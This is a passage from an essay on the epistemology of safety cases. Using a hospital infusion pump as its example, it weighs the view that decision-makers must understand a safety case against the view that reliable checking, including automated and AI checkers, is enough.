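2. A verdict covers only the system, surroundings and assumptions that the checker examined.
3. To tell whether a change has gone beyond these, a person must know what the safety argument depends on.
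4. A person who has only the verdict does not know this.
5. So a person who has only the verdict cannot tell when it has stopped applying.

Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, assumes the first two premises. It expects companies to control day-to-day changes to a safety case and to carry out a much broader review, normally at least every ten years. The review should consider ageing equipment, new research, modifications, lost staff and knowledge, and experience at similar plants elsewhere. It should be "open minded and challenging", and should not simply assert that existing procedures are safe. ONR warns that a lack of major accidents does not necessarily mean that a company is controlling its risks, so waiting for something to go wrong is no substitute for the review.

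Someone who trusts automated checking can reasonably answer that the hospital could rerun the checker after every change, or even every night. An unnoticed change that happens at a random time between ten-yearly reviews would go unexamined for five years on average, compared with twelve hours under nightly checks. A machine could therefore be far better than a committee at catching changes, provided they appear in the material the machine examines.

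It is hard to know when a check is due and what to give the checker. A new version of the pump's software has a version number, which can trigger a check automatically. But suppose the hospital replaces a ward's carpet with a hard floor, which makes the ward noisier, or the pharmacy switches to a more concentrated form of a drug, which nurses then give at one millilitre an hour. Nobody involved thinks of either as a change to the pump. A nightly check will keep accepting the safety case, because it still describes the quieter ward and the weaker form of the drug.

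If the hospital fed the checker live measurements of noise and flow rates, no nurse or pharmacist would have to realise that a check was due. But whoever chose those measurements would still need to know that the safety argument depends on noise and flow rates. Automation therefore reduces the number of people who need to understand the argument, perhaps to a handful, but not to zero unless the checker can also identify facts the argument has left out.

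The argument is weaker when the verdict comes with conditions. ONR expects a safety case to state the limits of its validity and to produce operating rules. If the pump's approval covers only adults and only flow rates above 50 millilitres an hour, a ward sister can apply both limits without knowing the reasons for them. The premise that someone with only a verdict cannot tell when it has lapsed is therefore false for any change the authors foresaw.

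It remains true for changes that nobody foresaw. Bloomfield draws on the philosopher Hannah Arendt, who wrote about events that break people's existing categories. In his reading, people are first inclined to force such an event into an old framework, and they begin to really understand it when they resist doing so. A nurse who sees an unfamiliar kind of failure might record it as a blocked line because the form has a box for blocked lines. To notice that the box is wrong, the nurse needs some idea of what the pump's designers meant by a blockage.

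### What people learn by doing the work

The last argument concerns the process of making a safety case:

1. People who write and examine a safety case by hand find weaknesses, and the designers then correct them.
2. These corrections are a large part of what makes the system safe.
3. If software produces the document, people do much less of this work.
4. So a system with a generated safety case will tend to be less safe than one with a handmade case, even if the two documents are identical.

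AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025), by Sofia Guerra and Heidy Khlaaf, applies this to nuclear licensing, where several companies are promoting language models for drafting documents faster. Guerra and Khlaaf argue that producing the documents is mainly a way to make sure that the people responsible for the risks understand and control them. They criticise a Microsoft proposal in which a user asks a model to describe a picture from a licence renewal application, and then to make a similar table for a project in Pennsylvania. They point out that someone who needs that sort of help would not be qualified to do the work.

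The report also relies on error rates for models from 2024 and 2025, which are now out of date. But the argument from effort would hold even if generated text contained no errors. Guerra says in AI Now Institute's *Power companies are using AI to build nuclear power plants* that nuclear energy is safe partly because people spend a lot of time on licensing and on learning from what goes wrong. Similarly, in a passage ONR quotes from his inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, Lord Cullen wanted the requirement for safety cases to get people thinking "as actively as they can" about reducing risks.

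But not all effort is useful. Bloomfield (2025), in *People struggle to produce good assurance cases*, distinguishes people who produce good cases because they struggle from those who do so despite struggling. Others struggle and produce bad cases. Automating the struggle saves time when it merely accompanies the work, but sacrifices valuable understanding when the struggle is the source of that understanding.

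One of Bloomfield's experiments shows how hard it is to separate drudgery from work that needs an engineer's attention. He had Google's Gemini Pro translate 285 claims from real safety cases into simple logical statements. The model preserved the meaning of 249 and changed or lost the meaning of the other 36, about 13%. Translating the 249 by hand would have been mostly drudgery. But Bloomfield also suggests that a claim which is hard to translate is probably complex and needs attention. Some of the claims were not full sentences. One began "Periodic review", with no verb, and the model added that the review had been performed. An engineer translating it by hand might have asked whether anyone had performed the review.

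The best objection is that much of the present effort is wasted. A review of nuclear regulation commissioned by the British government called for a fundamental reset of safety cases to remove duplication and simplify them. ONR's move away from paper safety is partly a response to that review. Copying the same description into four reports does not make a reactor safer, and if software did the copying, engineers would have more time to think about hazards. ONR (2026) explains that it used AI, with human oversight, to help draft its own revised principles.

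Defenders of the argument can agree that much of the work is wasteful but doubt that anyone can tell in advance which parts are. Bloomfield remarks that editorial problems can lead to "Eureka moments". When he used two language models to look for defeaters, he found that refining his questions helped him think clearly, but that the exercise could also displace real thinking and was "somewhat addictive". He has since proposed "designed friction", such as pauses and questions that make reviewers work through difficult reasoning before they accept it.

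ONR's draft rules on AI do not quite address this concern. They call for openness about the use of AI, and for the owner of a safety case to check that AI-generated material is fit for its purpose. These measures protect the quality of the document but do not replace what the engineers would have learned by writing it.

Nobody seems to have tested how much that is. Guerra and Khlaaf cite a NASA survey that found no studies of how automation affects the people who supervise this work. Bloomfield borrows the term "epistemic debt" from research on programmers who use AI to build more than they understand, but acknowledges that evidence from programming may not apply to safety engineering.

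An experiment could settle much of the question. Researchers could give 60 teams the same pump design, with ten weaknesses planted in it. Twenty teams would write the safety case by hand, 20 would review an AI-generated one, and 20 would receive an AI-generated one and spend the time they saved discussing hazards. The researchers would count the weaknesses left in each team's design, ignoring the quality of its safety case. A month later, they would take away the AI tools, tell the teams that nurses will use the pump at one millilitre an hour, and see which teams could work out the consequences.

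If the teams that wrote by hand did best, the effort of writing would be valuable. If the teams that discussed hazards did just as well as those that wrote by hand, the benefit would come from thinking about the pump, and software could safely do the writing. If all three groups did equally well, the argument from effort would fail, at least for systems as simple as a pump. A cheaper but less conclusive study could use the design records of past projects to count how many changes began with someone writing or reviewing the safety case.

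### Whose understanding each argument requires

Only the argument from responsibility is directly about the decision-maker. It requires them to understand the risk and the alternatives, which is much less than near-complete understanding. The argument from doubts also requires them to understand the doubts that remain at the time of approval. Engineers and reviewers whom the decision-maker has good reason to trust could do everything else that argument requires.

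The argument from change requires understanding from whoever is there when the change happens, and the person who approved the pump may have retired by then. ONR therefore expects a nuclear company to keep experts with a detailed and up-to-date understanding of its plants and safety cases, and to pass on the knowledge of experienced staff before they leave. The argument from effort requires work from the people who can change the design, because a chief executive who read 4,000 pages might learn a lot without making the pump any safer.

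A hospital could therefore satisfy all four arguments with a chief executive who understood fairly little, provided that the right engineers, pharmacists and nurses understood the rest, but it could satisfy none of them if nobody understood the pump. Whether the decision-maker or somebody else has the understanding matters less in the nuclear industry, because one company runs the plant, owns the safety case and answers for both, and FP.4 requires the company as a whole to have that understanding. It matters more to a hospital buying pumps, because the people who understand them best work for the manufacturer and want the hospital to buy them.

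## Arguments that reliable checking is enough

A hospital that does not want to rely on the manufacturer's engineers could have an independent checker examine the pump's safety case. On the reliable-checking view, a good enough checker gives the hospital all the assurance it needs, even if nobody there could explain the verdict. The main philosophical support for this view is reliabilism, the theory of justification that Elgin rejects.

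### Beliefs from reliable processes

Goldman (1979), in *What Is Justified Belief?*, argued that whether a belief is justified depends on how reliable the process that produced it is. Wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation produce unjustified beliefs, and these tend to be false, whereas perception, memory and good reasoning tend to produce true ones. Someone who sees a mountain goat from 30 yards away is better justified in believing that it is a mountain goat than someone who glimpses it in the distance, because people who get a good look are right more often.

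A reliable process can still make mistakes, so a justified belief can be false. Goldman does not say how reliable a process has to be, because the ordinary idea of justification he is describing is vague. A regulator would have to choose a minimum level of reliability.

People can also be justified in believing something without being able to say why. Goldman thinks that someone who learned a fact from excellent evidence years ago, but has since forgotten the evidence, is still justified in believing it because of how they came to hold the belief. Beddor (2026), in *Reliabilism and its Rivals*, describes this as a sharp break with a tradition going back to Descartes, in which whatever justifies a belief must be accessible to the believer's mind.

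Even perfect reasoning can lead from false premises to a false conclusion, so reasoning needs separate treatment. Goldman calls a process conditionally reliable if its results are mostly true when its inputs are true. The resulting belief is justified only if the person was also justified in believing the inputs. A program that examines only the reasoning in a safety case is conditionally reliable at best, so somebody else has to vouch for the 300 clamp trials. Goldman admits in a note that a series of fairly reliable processes may be very unreliable as a whole. If ten independent steps each go right 95% of the time, all ten go right only about 60% of the time.

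In his original theory, Goldman counts only processes inside the believer's head. A purchasing manager who trusts a checker is then using the process of believing what the checker reports, and the checker itself is part of the surroundings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) describes a later version by Sanford Goldberg, in which a belief based on someone's word is justified only if the informant was reliable too. The reliable-checking view needs something like Goldberg's version, because how the checker reached its verdict matters to the hospital.

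### Trusting other people's reasons

Most people believe that smoking causes lung cancer without having seen the studies. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argues that this is rational. A person can have good reasons to believe a claim because they have good reasons to think someone else does, even if they couldn't do the research, judge its quality or understand it. If such beliefs were irrational, people would become less rational as their society learned more, because each person could check a smaller share of what they believed.

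Hardwig goes further and claims that thinking for oneself is sometimes irrational. A patient whose doctors disagree should not read up a little and make their own diagnosis. Someone who insisted on independent judgement about everything would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs. He does allow a layperson to reject an expert's opinion if there is reason to think the expert is biased, lying or protecting colleagues. A hospital using an AI checker would also have to ask whether the checker might mislead it.

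Experts depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig's example is a 1983 particle physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and five groups in different places then analysed it to isolate 47 events. According to William Bugg, one of the authors, no single university or national laboratory could have done the experiment. Hardwig adds that many authors of such a paper will not even know how the team arrived at a given number in it. In his view, either a person can know something without having the evidence for it or fully understanding it, or the community knows it and no individual does. He suspects that philosophers will prefer the second description because it preserves the link between knowing something and understanding it.

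Hardwig's argument partly supports trust in a checker. He insists that a chain of trust must end with someone who has the evidence, and when he wrote in 1985, that meant a person. If a program checks the whole safety case and no person has followed it, the chain ends with the program. Koskinen argues in *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science* that such opaque tools do not fit the usual philosophical account of trust between scientists.

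Part of the difficulty may come from Hardwig's claim that a layperson who defers to an expert has no evidence for the conclusion, only evidence that the expert has some. Almassi's *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence* rejects that claim. If a reliable source's report is itself evidence, it matters less whether the chain of deference ends with a person. For example, a thermometer's reading is good evidence of the temperature even though the thermometer has no reasons for it.

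### Simulations that nobody can follow

Scientists already rely on processes too long for anyone to follow. The philosopher Paul Humphreys calls a process epistemically opaque to a person who does not know all the steps that matter to its result. For many computer simulations, no human could know them all, which seems to imply that nobody is justified in believing the results.

In *Grounds for Trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) reply that researchers are justified in believing a simulation's results if the simulation is reliable, a view they call computational reliabilism. Unlike Goldman, they also expect researchers to give reasons for thinking that their methods are reliable. These reasons are of four kinds, all of which come from outside the steps that nobody can follow. The table shows how each kind applies to a program that checks safety cases.

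| Source of reliability | For a simulation | For a checker of safety cases |
|---|---|---|
| Verification and validation | Show that the program solves its equations correctly, and compare the results with measurements | Show that the program applies its rules correctly, and compare its verdicts with how approved pumps perform on wards |
| Robustness analysis | See whether models with different structures give the same result | See whether checkers built in different ways reach the same verdict |
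| History | Keep a record of past successes and failures | Keep a record of past verdicts, including the wrong ones |
| Expert knowledge | Ask specialists whether the results make sense | Ask safety engineers whether the verdicts make sense |

Durán and Formanek consider verification and validation much stronger than expert knowledge, which they find fairly weak on its own because it can be idiosyncratic. But validation is harder for a safety checker than for many simulations. A weather forecaster learns by the next day whether the forecast was right, while a dangerous pump that a checker approved might harm nobody for years. Most tests of a checker would therefore have to use safety cases with known flaws.

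They also admit they cannot say where the chain of reliable processes ends. A test of the checker relies on the people who wrote the test, and they rely on their own methods. Every theory of justification has trouble with such regresses, so this one is not a special reason to reject automated checking. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) extends the theory from simulations to algorithms in general, and *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021) uses it to defend trust in medical AI that doctors cannot see inside.

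### The argument in steps

Together, these ideas support the following argument:

1. A safety case gives assurance if it gives the decision-maker justified confidence that the system is safe.
2. A checker's verdict gives justified confidence if the checker is reliable about cases of that kind, the decision-maker has good grounds for thinking so, and the decision-maker has no good reason to doubt this particular verdict.
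3. Some checkers are reliable about safety cases of some kinds.
4. A decision-maker can have good grounds for thinking so, and no good reason to doubt the verdict, without understanding the safety case.
5. So a safety case can give assurance without the decision-maker understanding it.

People who think the decision-maker must be able to answer for a risk will reject the first premise, because they want more from assurance than confidence. The third premise is a factual claim that someone has to establish for each checker. The fourth premise looks easy to satisfy if the checker has a long record, because a manager can count how often its past verdicts matched what happened afterwards.

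The conclusion applies only to the decision-maker. It doesn't follow that a safety case can give assurance when nobody understands it. That would require a checker whose reliability doesn't depend on anyone's understanding, and a way to test the checker that doesn't depend on such understanding either.

### The clairvoyant

Laurence BonJour argued in 1980 that a belief can come from a reliable process and still be unjustified. In his example, which Beddor retells, Norman is a clairvoyant whose hunches are always right, but he has never checked them and has no evidence that clairvoyance is possible. A hunch leads him to believe that the US president is in New York. If Norman thinks he is clairvoyant, he has no reason to think so, and if he doesn't, then as far as he can tell he has no way of knowing where the president is. BonJour concludes that Norman's belief is "epistemically irrational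 and irresponsible" either way, even though it is justified according to simple reliabilism.

In defence of reliabilism, Goldman later suggested that people judge beliefs by consulting mental lists of good and bad processes, and that clairvoyance resembles processes on the bad list. This may explain why people disapprove of Norman, but it does not show whether they are right to. It would also be little help with a new kind of checker that is not yet on anyone's list. Zalabardo, in *BonJour, Externalism and the Regress Problem*, replies that BonJour relies on a highly questionable idea of what it takes to believe responsibly. That may be a good defence of Norman, but a hospital executive has a duty to look into a pump before approving it, whatever duties ordinary believers have.

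The reliable-checking view has a simpler answer, because it requires a process known to be reliable. If an excellent but untested program accepts the pump's safety case, the hospital is in Norman's position, and the reliable-checking view agrees that the hospital has no assurance. Now suppose Norman writes down his next 200 hunches, checks them against the news, and finds that all 200 were right. He still has no idea how clairvoyance works, but it would be strange to call his next clairvoyant belief irresponsible. He lacked evidence of reliability at first, and he obtained it without understanding the process. BonJour's example therefore does not support the understanding requirement.

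The evidence that a checker is reliable does have to come from somewhere other than its own verdicts. The encyclopedia describes Jonathan Vogel's example of a driver, Roxanne, who has no independent reason to trust her fuel gauge. Each time it reads "full", she concludes that the tank is full and notes that the gauge was right. After many repetitions she decides that the gauge is reliable, but her method could never have counted against it. A hospital would make the same mistake if it treated every pump the checker accepted as a success for the checker, without looking at what happened on the wards.

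A different example is a bigger problem for the reliable-checking view. Goldman imagines that Jones has accurate memories of being seven. His parents, whom he has excellent reason to trust, falsely tell him that he had amnesia and that those memories are inventions. Jones keeps believing his memories anyway. His memory is reliable, but his beliefs no longer seem justified, because he ignores strong evidence against them. Goldman therefore adds a condition, which is roughly that a belief is justified only if the person would still hold it after properly using the evidence they already have.

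The hospital manager's confidence in a verdict therefore stops being justified once the manager has a good reason to doubt it. A ward report that a pump failed to sound its alarm is clearly such a reason. A memo announcing that the pharmacy has switched to a more concentrated drug is a reason only for someone who sees the connection with slow infusions. A manager who understands less recognises fewer facts as reasons for doubt, and so can have justified confidence more easily than a well-informed one, which is an awkward result. A defender can respond that the hospital as a whole must make proper use of what its staff know. That rule is sensible, but it again requires people who understand the safety case well enough to recognise a reason to doubt it.

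### Reliable at what?

A process can be very reliable or very unreliable depending on how one describes it. Conee and Feldman (1998), in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, give the example of Smith, who looks out of a window on a sunny afternoon and sees a maple tree. The events in Smith's eyes and brain happen only once, so only a type of process they belong to can have a success rate. But they belong to many types, including seeing, identifying trees, judging by leaf shape, and identifying a tree behind a solid obstruction (here, a window pane), and each type has a different rate. Until reliabilists say which type counts, their theory does not determine whether Smith's belief is justified.

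Conee and Feldman ask for a rule that picks out the type of process in a principled way, gives believable results, and does not rely on some other theory of justification. They compare a theory without such a rule to claiming that "the suitable type" of horse wins races, then deciding which type was suitable after seeing who won. Everyday categories are too broad, because a quick glance is enough to see that there is a tree but not to count its leaves. A category that includes only processes with exactly the same causes and the same resulting belief is too narrow, because any belief in a necessary truth would then come from a perfectly reliable process, even if it was a guess.

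Any figure for a checker's reliability depends on which class of cases is counted. Suppose a program has examined 1,000 safety cases with known flaws and caught 900 of them. Of the 1,000 cases, 100 were for medical devices, and it caught 80 of these. Ten of the medical device cases were for infusion pumps, and it caught nine. Its success rate is therefore 90% overall, 80% for medical devices and 90% for infusion pumps. For a new infusion pump, the last figure seems the most relevant, but nine out of ten is weak evidence. A standard 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 55% to over 99%. A narrower class may resemble the case being checked more closely, but it also contains fewer examples.

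Bishop replies that every plausible theory of justification has a version of this problem, because anyone who defends a belief by saying they reasoned reliably has to specify the kind of reasoning. The reply has some force here, because a reviewer who relies on understanding may also have a good record on pressure sensors and a poor one on software. People who prefer understanding to automated checking still have to ask how often reviewers who claim to understand are right, and on which subjects.

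Goldman later compared the problem to basketball. Henry watches Geraldine sink more than 80% of her shots and can reasonably call her method reliable, even if he can't describe it in detail. This holds as long as she keeps taking similar shots in similar conditions. If she moves to the other end of the court, Henry needs to know whether distance affects her accuracy.

James Beebe's proposal, which the encyclopedia summarises, comes closer to what a regulator would need. He recommends using the broadest class of processes in which every subdivision has the same success rate. The checker's records on pumps and ventilators can be combined if it does equally well on both, but its records on software and hardware have to be kept separate if it does worse on software. Critics object that this either fails to give a single answer or shrinks the class until being reliable just means being right.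 A regulator could manage that uncertainty by choosing the classes before seeing the results and looking for differences in success rate large enough to affect a decision.

But somebody has to suspect that a difference matters before looking for it. A regulator can't learn from a record alone to separate slow infusions from fast ones, because records contain only the categories that people thought to write down. Records also go out of date. Matthew Frise points out that weather forecasts are more reliable than they were 20 years ago, and a checker's record may likewise come from an earlier version of the software or from safety cases that people wrote by hand. The generality problem therefore does not refute the reliable-checking view, but it means somebody must understand what makes one safety case harder to check than another.

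### Computer proofs

Mathematics provides the clearest examples of people accepting a conclusion without following the reasoning. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. They reduced the problem to well over a thousand arrangements of regions and used a computer to check them, because nobody could have done it by hand.

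Thomas Tymoczko argued in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that mathematicians who accepted the four-colour theorem had changed their idea of a proof. Until then, a mathematician could survey a proof, which means going through it from beginning to end and seeing that it worked. He argued that part of the four-colour proof was closer to an experiment, because the grounds for believing it included evidence that a machine had worked properly. Durán contrasts algorithms, which people cannot survey, with mathematical proofs, which they can and often do. The four-colour proof fits both categories, because it is a mathematical proof that relies partly on an algorithm.

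Tyler Burge disagreed with Tymoczko about what kind of knowledge this was. In *Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds* (1998), he argued that a person who accepts a theorem from a computer can know it a priori, meaning that their justification does not rest on observation. In his view, people are entitled to accept an intelligible statement that a source presents as true unless they have a reason to doubt it, and the source can be a computer or another mathematician. The dispute makes little difference to safety assurance, since both philosophers thought mathematicians had good grounds for believing the theorem, but Burge's condition that the statement be intelligible matters more.

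If someone refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture in computer science, they could write the refutation as a formal proof and verify it with Lean, a modern proof checker. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true or false for *n* variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving up to three of the variables. Trying every choice takes about 2ⁿ steps. The hypothesis is that every method requires exponential time in the worst case. More exactly, for some constant *δ* above zero, no algorithm solves every case in 2^(*δn*) steps.

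If the proof checker Lean accepts a proof, people have excellent grounds for believing the result, even if nobody has followed the reasoning. Lean requires every step of a proof to be written out in a formal language. A small core program then tests whether each step follows by fixed rules from the axioms, definitions and earlier steps. If any step is missing or wrong, Lean rejects the proof, whoever wrote it.

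Lean's check establishes that a particular formal statement follows from particular axioms. People can take two precautions without any understanding of the theorem. They can run other, independently written checkers in case Lean's core program contains a bug, and they can have Lean list every axiom the proof uses in case an author slipped in an extra one.

The software, however, cannot check whether the formal statement means what its readers think it means. Suppose someone wrote a formal definition of running time that counted each multiplication as one step, however long the numbers. Computer scientists have known since the 1970s that a machine with such arithmetic could solve problems like 3-SAT quickly, because a few operations on huge numbers could do an enormous amount of work. Lean would correctly accept a proof that a fast algorithm exists under that definition, but the proof would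 not refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis. To rule out this kind of error, a person has to read and understand the definitions of 3-SAT, algorithm and running time. These might take up a few pages, whereas the proof could be any length. Exact checking therefore greatly reduces how much people need to understand, but they still need to understand the statement.

A mathematician may object that this leaves out understanding. If understanding is the real goal of mathematics, solving a famous problem is only a means to it.

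This objection has almost no bearing on whether a theorem is true, since a mathematician can be certain of a result and still be disappointed not to know why it holds. It also doesn't show that safety assurance needs understanding, because mathematics and safety assurance have different goals. A proof that nobody understands may be a poor contribution to mathematics, but a hospital mainly wants its patients to be unharmed. Understanding is valuable to the hospital if it helps prevent harm, and whether it does is a separate question.

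Computer proof is also an unusually favourable case for the reliable-checking view, because a formal proof fails if a step is left out. Engineers could write the last step of the pump's safety argument in Lean: if every hazard is under control, and these twelve are all the hazards, then the pump is acceptably safe. But "these twelve are all the hazards" would be a premise that somebody had typed in. If the list left out a hazard, that premise would be false, but the argument would still be valid and Lean would still accept it.

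### What a pass is worth

A checker of real safety cases has to deal with premises like that one, so it will sometimes be wrong. How much confidence its verdict justifies depends on how common flaws are, how many it misses, and how often it accepts sound cases:

P(flawed, given a pass) = P(flawed) × P(pass, if flawed) / [P(flawed) × P(pass, if flawed) + P(sound) × P(pass, if sound)]

In an example with invented figures, one safety case in five is flawed, and every checker, human or automated, passes 95% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 cases, 200 are flawed, and 760 of the 800 sound ones pass. An automated checker catches 90% of the flawed cases. A human reviewer understands the cases but catches only 35% of the flawed ones.

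| Who checks the 1,000 cases | Flawed cases that pass | Sound cases that pass | Chance that a case is flawed after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| Reviewer who catches 35% of flaws | 130 | 760 | 14.6% |
| Automated checker that catches 90% | 20 | 760 | 2.6% |
| The same checker, if half the flaws are omissions and it catches only 25% of those | 85 | 760 | 10.1% |

On the first set of figures, a hospital that insisted on the reviewer would be more than five times as likely to accept a flawed case as a hospital that relied on the automated checker. The reviewer's understanding does not make up for the 130 flawed cases that pass. This is the best argument for the reliable-checking view, and it assumes only that what matters is whether the case is flawed.

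In the last row, half of the 200 flawed cases state something wrong, and the checker still catches 90% of those, missing ten. The other half leave out something they should contain, and the checker misses 75 of them. The chance that a case is flawed despite passing rises almost fourfold, and nearly nine in ten of the flawed cases that pass have omissions.

Even so, the checker is better than the reviewer. If it missed every omission, 110 flawed cases would pass, and the chance of a flaw after a pass would be 12.6%. Poor performance on omissions therefore does not justify replacing this checker with this reviewer, but it may be a reason to use both. Suppose the 70 flawed cases that the reviewer catches all contain omissions, and that the reviewer's mistakes are independent of the checker's. Requiring cases to pass both then lowers the chance that a passing case is flawed from 10.1% to about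 4.3%. If the reviewer instead catches 35% of each kind of flaw, the chance falls only to about 7.1%. The reviewer has the same overall score in both situations, but is much more useful when it catches the flaws that the checker misses. Measured detection rates for omissions would show which situation is more realistic.

The reliability of a pass also depends on how many of the submitted safety cases are flawed. If hurried authors or language models produced so many bad cases that half were flawed, the original checker would still catch 90% of them, but a case that passed would have a 9.5% chance of being flawed. A hospital that knew only the catch rate would not notice that a pass had become weaker evidence that a case was sound.

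The hospital also might not know which row of the table describes its checker. The easiest way to measure a catch rate is to take sound safety cases, insert errors into the text, and count how many the checker finds. A checker that catches 90% of written errors and 25% of omissions would score 90% on that test. The hospital would conclude that a safety case that passed had a 2.6% chance of containing a flaw, when the real chance was 10.1%.

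## The claim that only understanding reveals what is missing

When a nurse takes the tubing out of the pump, the drug can run into the patient by gravity, and none of the twelve hazards in the pump's safety case covers this. While the tubing is in place, the pump squeezes it, which both pushes the fluid along and keeps it from flowing freely. Once the tubing is out, nothing holds the fluid back unless somebody has closed a clamp, and the patient may receive in minutes a dose meant to last for hours.

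This hazard, known as free flow, is real and can be fatal. Rob Schluth of ECRI, a non-profit that evaluates medical equipment, writes that ECRI warned about it in 1982 and that many pumps had an effective safeguard by the early 2000s. TechNation, a magazine for people who maintain hospital equipment, reports that before then nurses had to remember to close the clamp by hand. Safeguards can fail, and staff sometimes unknowingly defeat them. ECRI ranked infusion errors, including free flow, as the top health technology hazard for 2017.

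### Why checking each step does not help

Everything the pump's safety case states about the twelve hazards is true. But its conclusion that the pump is acceptably safe also depends on the unstated, false premise that there are no other hazards.

A reviewer can catch a false statement by checking it. If the case reported 300 clamp trials and the laboratory had done only 30, the reviewer could ask for the records. But free flow has no row in the table, so checking every row won't reveal that it is missing. The FDA suggests tracing every identified hazardous situation to at least one control, but this pump would pass that check because nobody identified free flow.

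Suppose two pumps are identical except that one has a valve that shuts when the tubing comes out. The same safety case could accompany both, and everything in it about the twelve hazards would be true of both. A checker that sees only the text must give both pumps the same verdict, so it will either accept the dangerous pump or reject the safe one.

If the author writes the missing premise down, as Rushby recommends, the omission becomes a false statement. Reviewers can then ask what supports it, such as how well the team's method of looking for hazards has worked before. The FDA recommends a separate argument that the hazard analysis is complete, whereas Rushby would keep the claim in the main argument. Either way, reviewers know which claim to question, but they cannot tell from the text whether it is true.

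### The argument and its premises

Some people conclude from such examples that finding omissions takes a person who understands the system. Their argument has five premises:

1. Checking a text tests only what the text contains.
2. A text does not contain its omissions or its unstated assumptions.
3. To find them, a reviewer must compare the text with an independent picture of the system.
4. Having such a picture is understanding the system.
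5. Only people have such a picture.
6. So only a person who understands the system can find what its safety case leaves out.

The claim that checking tests only what the text contains is slightly too strong. A strict check of the reasoning would reveal the gap in the argument about the pump and show that it needs another premise. It might even identify that premise as "these are all the hazards", without establishing whether it is true.

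A text can also contain clues to what it omits. The pump uses sterile single-use tubing to control contamination, so nurses must take the tubing out of the pump after each use. A reader who knows that bags of fluid usually hang above the patient could infer, without having seen this pump, that gravity might then drive fluid into the patient.

Reviewers do need something outside the text, but it need not be a mental model of the system. The FDA's guidance includes uncontrolled flow among its example hazards, so a clerk or a simple program could find the gap by comparing two lists. But the comparison might not be enough to fix the pump. The FDA lists three causes: broken valves, a pump placed much higher than the patient's infusion site, and damage to the fluid path. A manufacturer could deal with all three and still sell a pump that allows uncontrolled flow whenever a nurse removes the tubing.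 The FDA warns that its tables are only examples, and tells manufacturers to look for further hazards and to consult complaints, recalls and incident reports.

Even knowledge in someone's head may fall short of understanding. A nurse trained to close the clamp first might notice that the safety case never mentions this step, without being able to explain what the clamp does. Memory is enough for hazards that somebody has already met. For a new hazard, somebody or something has to predict how the system will behave in a situation nobody has recorded, and prediction is one of the abilities that make up understanding.

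The premise that only people have such a picture is a factual claim, and its truth could change over time. If understanding is a set of abilities, researchers can test a program for them, much as Barrett and colleagues propose to test decision-makers. If understanding instead requires consciousness by definition, machines might lack it, but the argument's defenders would need a new reason to think that consciousness helps anyone find a missing hazard. The argument fails if "understanding" means a set of abilities in one premise and something only people can have in the next.

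A comparison between people and machines is also fair only if both have the same information. An engineer who has handled the pump knows things that the safety case doesn't contain. If a program misses free flow when given only the text, that is weak evidence about what it could do with the design drawings, a simulator and decades of incident reports.

### What a perfect judge cannot certify

*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is mainly about language models that write answer keys and software tests, but it proves a result that applies to any reviewer of a list, human or machine.

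Suppose some of a finite set of candidates belong on a list. The reviewer can name any candidate and learn for certain whether it belongs, but can check fewer candidates than the list leaves out. The reviewer also has no independent information about how many items the list should have or what it should cover.

This reviewer can find every wrong entry by asking about each item on the list. It cannot establish that nothing is missing:

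1. After the reviewer has asked all its questions, at least one candidate off the list remains unexamined. Call it *x*.
2. In one possible world *x* belongs on the list, and in another it does not. The two worlds are otherwise identical.
3. The reviewer would have received the same answers in both worlds.
4. So the reviewer cannot tell which world it is in, and cannot certify that the list is complete.

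If the pump had 1,000 conceivable fault states and twelve were on the list, a reviewer could learn that 987 of the other 988 are not hazards and still not know whether the last one is. Real reviewers are worse off, because nobody can write down every conceivable fault state.

The result applies equally to an engineer with 30 years' experience and to a computer program, so it gives no reason to prefer people. Chen and colleagues point out that it concerns only certifying that nothing is missing, and that a reviewer may still notice an omission. For example, someone who happens to think of free flow can confirm the hazard with one question.

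Assurance has never required certainty, so a reviewer might have justified confidence in a list without being able to certify it. But that confidence requires a good reason for choosing which candidates to check, as well as good judgement about each one. Choosing at random gives surprisingly little reassurance. If the reviewer picks 300 of the 988 unlisted states at random and finds no hazards, there could still be as many as eight among the rest, at the usual 95% confidence level.

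Chen and colleagues also show that reviewers who only remove wrong entries cannot make a list more complete. Suppose a list contains 12 of a pump's 13 hazards and two entries that are not hazards. Review can raise the share of correct entries from 12 out of 14 to 12 out of 12, but the list will still be missing one hazard however many times the reviewers meet. They may become more confident because the list has fewer errors. In the experiments accompanying the proof, language models also found planted omissions much less often than planted wrong entries.

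### What could show that a list is complete

One way to tell that a list is incomplete is to know how many items it should contain. An engineer who knew that the pump had 13 hazards could tell that a table of 12 was incomplete, though not which hazard was missing. Nobody knows the true number, but two teams working separately could estimate it the way ecologists estimate animal populations. Suppose one team lists 12 hazards, the other lists 10, and 8 appear on both lists. The estimated total is 12 × 10 ÷ 8 = 15. The teams have found 14 between them, so about one is probably still missing. This works only if the teams' oversights are independent. If both teams overlooked what happens after an infusion ends, the estimate would be too low.

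Another way is to replace the list with a rule. Chen and colleagues recommend asking a language model for a rule where one exists, and letting a program work out which items the rule covers. A rule for the pump might be that the drug must never reach the patient faster than the set rate. An engineer could describe the pump by whether the tubing is in or out, whether the clamp is open or closed, and whether the motor is running or stopped. A program could then check all eight combinations. The two with the tubing out and the clamp open break the rule, so the program would find free flow even if no one had thought of it.

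The program covers every state of the engineer's model, which may not be every state of the pump. If the engineer had treated the tubing as a fixed part, only four combinations would remain and none would break the rule. The reviewer therefore has the same problem as before, and must now judge whether the three facts are enough, though a missing fact about how nurses use the pump may be easier to notice than a missing hazard.

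### Guide words

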